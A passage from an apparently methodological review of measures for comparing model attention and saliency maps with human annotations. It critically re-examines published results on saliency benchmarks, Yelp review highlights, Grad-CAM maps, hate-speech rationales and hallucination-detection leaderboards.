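The result is the average distance, in words, that attention has to move, from 0 to $n-1$. C's main error takes little movement to correct, because its excess attention on "plot" has to move only one word to reach "drags". C therefore scores 0.23, which is better than A's 0.28. A's errors are smaller, but some of its attention has to move further.

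Nearness is meaningful in pictures, where an eye-tracker may be slightly off and neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. In text it is less reliable. "Drags" is as close to "but" as it is to "plot", though it forms a statement only with "plot". EMD can also score attention that falls between two targets as well as attention on one of them. If people divided their attention equally between "drags" and "superb", a model with all its attention on the second "the" would have a distance of 2.5 words, and so would a model with all its attention on "superb".

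### How the measures rank saliency models

Researchers have tested many of these measures on saliency models, programs that predict where people will look in a picture. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight measures on 300 photographs. Their human maps came from 39 people, who looked at each picture for two seconds.

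The test of how the measures treat missing regions starts with the human map itself and sets a random part of its above-average pixels to zero. The table gives the resulting loss as a percentage of the distance between a perfect score and the score of an even map.

| Above-average pixels removed | EMD | Pearson | Histogram intersection | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 33% | 122% |
| 50% | 3% | 30% | 61% | 270% |
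| 75% | 17% | 50% | 82% | 391% |

A map that was still correct at three quarters of the important points had a worse KL divergence than a map with no information. EMD hardly changed, because attention from nearby pixels could fill the gaps. EMD penalises extra regions mainly when they are far from where people looked. Pearson correlation penalises missing and extra regions equally, so it can't show which kind of error a model makes. AUROC largely ignores extra regions with low values.

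The same sensitivity to zeros affects comparisons between people. Bylinskii and colleagues used one person's map to predict where the others looked, and compared it with a blob in the middle of the picture. The person's map did better by Pearson correlation (0.53 against 0.38), but the blob did better by histogram intersection (0.45 against 0.38) and KL divergence (1.24 against 6.19). Even a uniform map had a better KL divergence (2.09) than the person's map. One person looks at only four to six points in two seconds, which leaves most of that person's map at or near zero. A sparse attention map could score poorly for the same reason, even if its few peaks were in the right places.

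The measures also ranked existing saliency models differently. Rankings by Pearson correlation, histogram intersection, EMD, AUROC and normalised scanpath saliency (a close relative of Pearson) had correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 with one another. KL divergence fell in a separate group. Histogram intersection is a borderline case. Bylinskii and her co-authors also say it ranks models differently because it is sensitive to missing regions. The measures agreed much more once developers had tuned their models' blur, scale and centre bias, so much of the disagreement came from these general properties of the maps rather than from which objects a model had found.

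For a benchmark that accepts any kind of map, they recommend Pearson correlation or normalised scanpath saliency. They prefer KL divergence for models presented as predicting probabilities. Where the relative importance of regions matters, as in cropping a picture, they suggest histogram intersection or normalised scanpath saliency. Borji (2018), in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, likewise notes that rankings often differ between measures, and that researchers commonly regard the measures as complementary.

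These recommendations only partly apply to text. Attention weights form a distribution that sums to 1, so the divergences and histogram intersection suit them. But a sentence has a few dozen words, while a photograph has many thousands of pixels, so each missing word can greatly affect the score.

### Which measures match people's own judgements?

One could also choose the measure that agrees best with people who compare maps by eye. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 16 participants a picture, its human map and two predicted maps, and asked which prediction was more similar to the human map. Comparing every pair of seven prediction methods on 400 pictures made 8,400 questions, which every participant answered. On 79.5 per cent of the questions, at least 10 of the 16 gave the same answer, compared with about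 45 per cent expected if they had all been guessing.

Xia and his co-authors then checked how often each measure's ranking matched the participants' choice of map, giving more weight to questions on which the participants agreed. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. Shuffled AUC was the best existing measure, at 72.8 per cent. It is a version of AUROC that takes its negative points from where people looked in other pictures, so a map that only favours the centre gets no credit. A symmetrical version of KL divergence was the worst, at 42.9 per cent. On a subset of 50 pictures, Pearson correlation reached 55.9 per cent, histogram intersection 50.9 and EMD 47.9, while a neural network trained on the participants' answers for other pictures reached 88.8.

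The direct graded measures did poorly here, but the way the maps were displayed probably put them at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues adjusted the grey levels so that all the maps had a similar spread of light and dark, which made faint regions visible but hid how concentrated the original maps were. Participants could see which regions ranked higher, but not by how much, while histogram intersection and KL divergence used the magnitudes that the display had hidden.

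An earlier study by members of the same team used coloured maps without this adjustment. Bylinskii and colleagues report that the participants' ranking of models in that study was closest to the rankings produced by normalised scanpath saliency, Pearson correlation and histogram intersection. The set of prediction methods may also have favoured shuffled AUC. One of the seven was the average of all the human maps, which is brightest in the centre. It appeared in 6 of the 21 pairs for each picture, and participants usually preferred the other map. Shuffled AUC is designed to give central maps a low score.

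Participants who compared pictures of maps said they relied mainly on the overlap of the brightest and darkest regions, and many preferred simple, regular shapes. But what people notice in such pictures is a separate question from whether a model distributes its attention as people do, and a preference for regular shapes is no reason to score a model's attention higher.

### Averaging over texts

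To get one score for many texts, a study can calculate the measure for each text and average the results, or pool the words of all the texts and calculate it once. Deutsch and colleagues describe the same choice in machine translation, where the competition they study has used both methods.

Pooling words from different texts can inflate the correlation between human and model attention weights. Suppose one text has 4 words and another has 20, so the average weight is 0.25 in the first and 0.05 in the second, for both people and the model. Within each text, the human and model weights are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of half the average. When the 24 words are pooled, the Pearson correlation is 0.64, only because both human and model weights are higher on average in the shorter text.

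Histogram intersection is safer because each text's attention sums to 1, so pooling the texts gives the same result as averaging their scores. With graded IoU, the two results can differ. If two texts had intersections of 0.90 and 0.51, like models A and B, their IoUs would average 0.58, but the IoU of the pooled sums would be 0.54. Wang, Ning and Blaschko similarly distinguish the IoU of single images from the IoU of a whole dataset, and warn that a network trained for one may do worse on the other.

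Averaging correlations by text has its own problem, because a correlation is undefined when all the values in a map are equal. This happens, for example, when every annotator marks the only word in a one-word text, or when a rounded attention map is flat. In practice, researchers leave such texts out, and Deutsch and colleagues show how this can distort a result. They sorted the scores of one translation metric into a few equal-width groups, which made many scores equal. The average correlation rose by a large margin because the correlations for difficult sentences became undefined and those sentences were dropped. A study that averages correlations should therefore report how many texts remain for each model and compare models on the same texts.

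Texts that nobody marked, such as the HateXplain posts labelled normal, have no normalised human map, so a study should leave them out for every model.

| Research question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank words in the same order as people? | Kendall's τ-b or Spearman correlation | How ties were handled and the highest score they allow |
| Do attention and human values rise and fall together, however concentrated they are? | Pearson correlation | Whether one or two large values decide the result |
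| How much attention do the model and people place on the same words? | Histogram intersection, which equals graded Dice for normalised maps | The score of an even map |
| Do two scores on the same 0-to-1 scale have the same size? | Graded IoU with min and max | Whether either map was normalised |
| Does the model neglect words that people consider important? | KL divergence from human to model | The constant added to zeros |
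| How different are the whole distributions, including attention to unmarked words? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | The logarithm base and whether it is the square root |
| Is the model's attention close to the right place? | Earth mover's distance | The unit of distance and why nearness matters |

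## Do published verdicts change with the cutoff or the measure?

A cutoff can reverse the ranking of models B and C in the film sentence, but an invented example can't show how often this happens with real models. That requires studies that score the same model output in more than one way and report all the results. Few studies do this, but three have published enough detail to check.

### Restaurant reviews with three annotators each

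In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) collected highlights for 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. Three crowdworkers read each review, decided whether it was positive or negative, then highlighted the words that indicated this. The dataset, Yelp-HAT, has separate sets of reviews with 50, 100 and 200 words.

Sen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify the reviews. Two were recurrent networks with attention. The unidirectional one reads from left to right, so its vector for a word contains nothing about the words that follow, while the bidirectional one reads in both directions. The third, a rationale model, selects some words and classifies the review from those alone.

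The study measured agreement by AUROC, calculated for each review and then averaged. AUROC needs a binary human mask, and the study used three kinds: each annotator's highlights, the words that all three annotators marked, and the words that at least one marked.

| Review length | Human mask | Average words in mask | Bidirectional | Unidirectional | Rationale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | all three marked | 5 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
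| 50 words | any one marked | 22 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 100 words | all three marked | 6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 100 words | any one marked | 30 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 200 words | all three marked | 11 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 200 words | any one marked | 45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

On 50-word reviews, the bidirectional network leads the unidirectional one by 0.20 against the consensus mask, 0.06 against the union, and between 0.10 and 0.12 against single annotators. The bidirectional network wins each time, but whether the two networks' attention looks fairly similar or very different depends on which mask a paper reports.

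The word counts help explain this. In a 50-word review, the three annotators marked about 10, 12 and 12 words, or 34 marks on 22 different words. All three marked the same five words, so about two words had two marks and about 15 had one. Roughly two thirds of the union mask is therefore words that a single person marked.

The bidirectional network hardly distinguishes words with one or two marks from unmarked words. It ranks a consensus word above another word 79 per cent of the time, and presumably does at least as well when the other word is unmarked. Given its union score of only 0.64, it can then rank words with one or two marks above unmarked words at most about 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives at most 58 per cent for the unidirectional network. (Both figures assume every review has the average number of marks.) So nearly all of the difference between the networks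 concerns the few words that every annotator marked. Using the share of annotators who marked each word would have shown this directly, but it can't be seen from either mask alone.

The choice of mask also affects Sen and colleagues' conclusion that machine attention resembles human attention less as reviews get longer. For the bidirectional network, the AUROC falls by 0.16 between 50 and 200 words on the consensus mask, but by only 0.04 on the union mask. For the unidirectional network, it rises slightly on both masks.

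The table contains one reversal. On 100-word reviews, the rationale model scores higher than the unidirectional network against the consensus mask (0.59 to 0.57) but lower against the union (0.54 to 0.58). The first difference is about as large as the variation Sen and colleagues report for each score, so it is weak evidence of a real lead. The rationale model also scored higher when they compared the parts of speech that people and networks selected (0.53 to 0.44). Which of the two models is more human therefore depends on the comparison used, though neither is very close to people.

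The consensus mask may also be empty for some reviews. Annotators gave one lukewarm review different labels, and one marked "go for it" while another marked "otherwise look elsewhere". If reviews with an empty mask were left out, the consensus scores would average over clearer reviews than the union scores do, which could account for some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.64.

### Are people closer to each other than the network is to them?

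Sen and colleagues also compared the annotators with one another. On 50-word reviews, the AUROC between two people's highlights was 0.73 to 0.75. The bidirectional network scored 0.79 against the consensus, which makes it look as if the network agrees with people better than they agree with one another.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is based on the words that all three people marked, which are probably the easiest to find, and the other on a single person's highlights. Against single annotators, the network scored 0.69 or 0.70, lower than the human figure.

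Even that comparison is unfair, this time to the people. The network ranks all 50 words, while a person's highlights only divide them into two groups. When the scores are themselves binary, AUROC reduces to a simple average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12\left(\text{share of marked words selected} + \text{share of unmarked words left out}\right)$$

Model C in the film sentence shows how much this can matter. Its graded attention has an AUROC of 0.92 against the majority mask. If the same attention were reduced to a highlight of its top two words, "superb" and "plot", the highlight would include one of the two marked words and leave out five of the six unmarked ones, and the AUROC would fall to 0.67.

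The annotators are like the second version of C. They may well have had a finer sense of which words mattered, but the task gave them no way to express it. The true gap between human agreement and the network's agreement with people is therefore probably wider than the measured gap between 0.70 and 0.75.

Cutting the network's map to the number of words that the other person marked would make the comparison fairer. So would ranking words by how many of two annotators marked them and testing this ranking against the third annotator, which would give the human side three levels instead of two. The rationale model already produces a binary selection, so its 0.62 or 0.63 against single annotators can be compared with the human 0.73 to 0.75. Some of its deficit against the bidirectional network comes from having no ranking to score.

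### Object outlines and ten-annotator maps

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared a graded human map with a binary mask of a different kind, using an image classifier and 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Their model maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the classifier's score for a class. These are saliency maps, not attention weights, but comparing them with human maps raises the same problem.

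For the human maps, ten crowdworkers drew around the areas of each picture that best explained the label, such as "cat". Each pixel's value reflects how many people included it. Mohseni and colleagues then removed everything outside the animal's exact outline, to correct for unsteady hands. The binary mask set every pixel of the animal to 1. They scored each Grad-CAM map against both the human map and the mask as 1 minus the mean absolute error, so higher scores are better. Neither comparison requires a cutoff on the model's map.

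The two scores correlated at 0.896 across the pictures. Mohseni and colleagues also fitted a line to the scores, which differed significantly from the line where the two scores are equal. They conclude that the human map contains information that the outline lacks.

This may be true, but the test doesn't establish it. Suppose an animal fills 30 per cent of a picture and the average human value inside the outline is 0.5. A saliency map of all zeros has an error of 0.30 against the outline and 0.15 against the human map. The scores differ only because the human map adds up to less. They would differ just as much if the annotators had shown no preference for any part of the animal and every pixel inside the outline had a value of 0.5.

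The correlation has a similar weakness. An animal's size affects the error against both masks, so the two scores could correlate across pictures of small and large animals even if the masks emphasised different parts of the body.

Ratings provide better evidence. Mohseni and colleagues showed the Grad-CAM maps to 200 other crowdworkers, who rated from 1 to 10 how well the system explained the object in the picture. These ratings correlated at 0.428 with the maps' scores against the human map and at 0.268 with their scores against the outline.

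The second figure may be a slip. Mohseni and colleagues give a p-value of 0.002 for the larger correlation and one below 0.001 for the smaller, which can't both be right if the correlations cover the same pictures. They also report a regression slope of 0.313 for the outline, and in their two other analyses the slope equals the correlation. With 100 pictures, a correlation of 0.313 would have a p-value of about 0.002. The intended correlation may therefore be 0.313, with the p-values swapped. It would still differ significantly from 0.428 on a standard test for two correlations that share a variable, with a p-value of about 0.006.

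The graded human map predicted people's ratings better than the outline did, but this may not be because it was graded. The outline is not a thresholded human map, and the two also emphasise different parts of the picture. When annotators explained why a picture showed an animal, they often chose the face. A mask of the pixels that at least five of ten people selected might contain little else, whereas the outline also includes the legs and tail. The study doesn't separate the effect of emphasising different parts from the effect of having intermediate values.

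A third score would show how much the graded values matter. One could threshold the ten-annotator maps at five votes, score the same Grad-CAM maps against them, and correlate the result with the same ratings. A correlation near 0.43 would mean the graded values added little, and one near 0.3 would mean the threshold removed most of the benefit. Mohseni and colleagues made their masks public, so this would need no new annotators.

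The ratings are an imperfect standard. No participant rated any map below 3, even when it covered only one of several animals and scored under 0.3 against both masks. Participants also penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for including background. When Mohseni and colleagues repeated the study with LIME, which produces blockier maps, the relation between ratings and scores changed, so the maps' appearance seems to have affected the ratings too.

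A correlation of 0.896 means that the two masks mostly agree on which pictures Grad-CAM handled well. It is still unknown whether they would also agree on which of several explanation methods is best, as Brandl and colleagues tested with gaze and annotated answers.

### Training on hard, union and soft rationales

Muscato and colleagues report the sharpest contradiction between measures. They trained hate-speech classifiers on different versions of the human rationales and scored each classifier on several measures. Because the rationales are the training target, changing them also changes the model's attention, unlike in the studies of reviews and photographs.

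One classifier, SRA (supervised rational attention), is by Eilertsen and colleagues and learns labels and attention together. The other, MRP (masked rationale prediction), first learns to predict hidden parts of a rationale and then learns the labels. Muscato and colleagues used hard rationales (the majority mask), the union of all marks, randomly sampled tokens, and soft rationales as training targets. For the soft rationales, they tried several loss functions, which measure how far the output is from the target. They used English posts from HateXplain and Portuguese comments from HateBRXplain.

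The table gives the scores for plausibility. Only AUPRC uses the model's graded scores.

| Model and training target | English: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Portuguese: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HateXplain model, soft | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | – | – | – |
| MRP, hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
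| MRP, soft (original loss) | – | – | – | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| MRP, soft (squared error) | 0.301 | 0.373 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.466 | 0.526 |
| MRP, soft (KL divergence) | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | – | – | – |
| SRA, hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft ("soft loss") | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
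| SRA, soft (KL divergence) | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

On the English posts, training MRP on the union instead of the majority mask raises IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowers AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. Token F1 barely changes, from 0.504 to 0.534. Whether the union brings the model's rationales closer to human ones therefore depends on the measure.

Oddly, IoU-F1 changes a lot while token F1 changes little. In their appendix, Muscato and colleagues define IoU-F1 as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which for a single text equals token F1. If the published figures came from this formula and both columns were averages over the same texts, the columns would be identical. Applying the formula to the average IoU wouldn't explain the difference either, because that could only make IoU-F1 higher than token F1, and it is lower in all 19 rows of results.

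The main text of the paper describes IoU-F1 differently, with a threshold of 50 per cent overlap, as in the ERASER benchmark. This description fits the figures better. If people marked a ten-word phrase and a model selected five of those words and no others, its token F1 would be 0.67, but the phrase would count as missed because the overlap is not above one half. With a sixth word, token F1 would rise to 0.75 and the phrase would count as found. A slight improvement across many posts could therefore more than triple IoU-F1. If this is what happened, the jump from 0.141 to 0.495 reflects the extra cutoff more than a large change in the words selected.

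The AUPRC of 0.239 is also hard to explain. In a HateXplain post of average length, ranking the tokens at random would give an average precision of about 0.33. The union-trained model therefore appears to rank tokens worse than chance, even though its token F1 is among the better scores for MRP.

The F1 and AUPRC results would be difficult to produce from one set of attention weights. Suppose a 23-token post has six marked tokens, and the model's six highest-scoring tokens include three of them. Its token F1 is 0.50, and its average precision can't be below 0.30, even if the marked tokens rank last both among those six and among the rest. Unless the model selected a much larger part of each post, the two results probably come from different scores or different sets of posts. It is also unclear how the AUPRC treats soft human values. The MRP result is a warning about how much measures can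 diverge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thresholding.

### How firm is a correlation of 0.01?

Across the ten English configurations, IoU-F1 and AUPRC have a Pearson correlation of 0.01. Taken at face value, this means that a model's score on one measure would not help predict its score on the other.

Ten configurations are too few to tell whether the measures are unrelated or agree moderately well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.64, and even that assumes ten independent results, but the configurations are variants of three models. Leaving out either the hard or the union version of MRP raises the correlation to 0.18, and leaving out both raises it to 0.37. The correlation on the Portuguese comments is 0.35.

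Token F1 also uses a binary mask, but its correlation with AUPRC is higher, at 0.50 in English and 0.65 in Portuguese. This suggests that the phrase-level cutoff in IoU-F1 causes much of the disagreement, so the difference between binary and graded comparison does not explain all of it.

Muscato and colleagues also tested whether hard and soft measures differ significantly, for example by comparing each configuration's IoU-F1 with its AUPRC. This test doesn't show whether the measures rank models differently. Because the measures have different scales, one can be consistently higher than the other even if both rank the models in the same order. Two measures can also have the same average but rank the models in opposite orders.

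### Do softer rationales score better on every measure?

Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft measures favour softer representations, meaning soft rationales and intermediate ones such as the union. The table only partly supports this conclusion.

Two models (SRA and MRP), two languages and three plausibility measures give twelve comparisons between training targets. The hard target does best in six of them. For MRP, it has the best AUPRC in both languages and the best token F1 in Portuguese. For SRA, it has the best scores on all three measures in Portuguese.

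The hard target won six of the twelve comparisons. If the target made no difference, it would be expected to win only about 2.7, because each comparison sets one hard configuration against three or four softer ones. Muscato and colleagues also chose the configurations in the table because they performed well, and they had several loss functions to choose from for the soft targets.

One of the six wins for softer targets is hard to count as support. The highest English IoU-F1, 0.557, came from the version of SRA trained on randomly sampled tokens. If training on random tokens brings attention closer to human attention than training on the majority's or everyone's marks, then differences of this size are probably noise, or the measure doesn't capture agreement very well.

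The wider set of results has 14 measures in each of the two languages, covering plausibility, classification, faithfulness and the concentration of the rationales. A hard target scores best on 10 of these 28 measures and ties for best on another. Only 4 of the 19 configurations used hard targets, so chance alone would give them about six wins.

Models trained on soft targets have the best results in both languages on all three measures that compare a model's predicted labels with the spread of annotators' labels. This is expected, because they were trained on that spread. But these measures test how well models predict disagreement about labels, so the results are only weak evidence about where the models' attention falls.

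On Portuguese, SRA scores lower with the KL version of the soft target than with the hard target, but the size of the drop depends on the measure. IoU-F1 falls sharply, from 0.716 to 0.429, while AUPRC falls only from 0.831 to 0.814. Since each Portuguese comment has only two annotators, the binary scores may also depend heavily on whether the 0.5 threshold includes a share of exactly 0.5.

Each configuration was trained with a single fixed random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary with other seeds. Without that estimate, small differences such as 0.539 against 0.530 can't be interpreted. A change as large as the one in MRP's AUPRC is less likely to be due to the seed alone, but a few runs with other seeds would show whether it is.

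Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate rationales for 40 English posts. Their ratings might have shown which measure to trust, as in the study of Grad-CAM maps, but the participants saw only rationales from a soft version of SRA. We therefore can't tell whether they would have preferred those from a model trained on hard or union rationales.

### Rankings of hallucination detectors

Competitions to detect hallucinations provide a larger test, though they don't concern attention. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or has no basis in the input. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, by Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), 43 teams built systems to find the hallucinated parts of chatbot answers in 14 languages. Several annotators marked each answer, so the organisers had to decide how to use the share of annotators who marked each part.

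*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) says that a hard label covers text that more than half of the annotators marked, and a soft label covers text that at least one marked. The task's organisers scored hard labels by IoU and soft labels by Spearman correlation with the annotators' values.

A system can score very differently on IoU and correlation. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports an IoU of 0.032 and a correlation of 0.422 for its English system. The system's scores apparently carried some information about which characters people had marked, but the spans it selected almost entirely missed them. This is one extreme case, so it doesn't show whether rankings generally change.

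A successor competition allows a better check because its organisers published complete leaderboards with both measures. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 teams' systems for detecting hallucinations in answers to questions about pictures. The correlation again uses graded human values, but the IoU's cutoff for human annotations has changed from a majority to a union, so every character that any annotator marked now counts.

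The rankings by correlation and by IoU are very similar. The Spearman correlation between them is about 0.96 on both the English leaderboard (28 entries) and the French one (21 entries). In each of English, French and Chinese, the same team comes first on both measures. Further down, some teams change places. In English, Sckwoky is 11th by correlation and 5th by IoU, while dynamos is 5th by correlation and tied for 10th by IoU. Among the ten English entries with the highest correlation scores, the two rankings correlate at only 0.78.

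Most of these changes could be due to chance. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test set, the leading English system's rank by correlation varied between 1st and 10th. The choice of examples also mattered more than the choice of measure. In English, rankings on randomly chosen model outputs and on hallucinations written by people correlated at about 0.8, whichever measure was used.

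The two measures agree partly because of how they are defined, though. A system gets full credit on both when it marks nothing in an answer that contains no hallucination, so an English baseline that never marks anything scores 0.155 on each. The real systems left between 31 and 46 per cent of answers unmarked, depending on the language, so a good part of every score comes from cases where the two measures must agree.

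Agreement may also be lower for attention. Many teams tuned their systems on annotated examples, some with a separate threshold for each language, and the systems gave most characters a score of exactly zero, so their graded output was already close to a mask. Softmax attention weights are all positive, so the rule that counts every character with a positive score would select the whole text. In the film sentence, all three models would then have the same IoU, 0.5, with the union of the annotators' marks.
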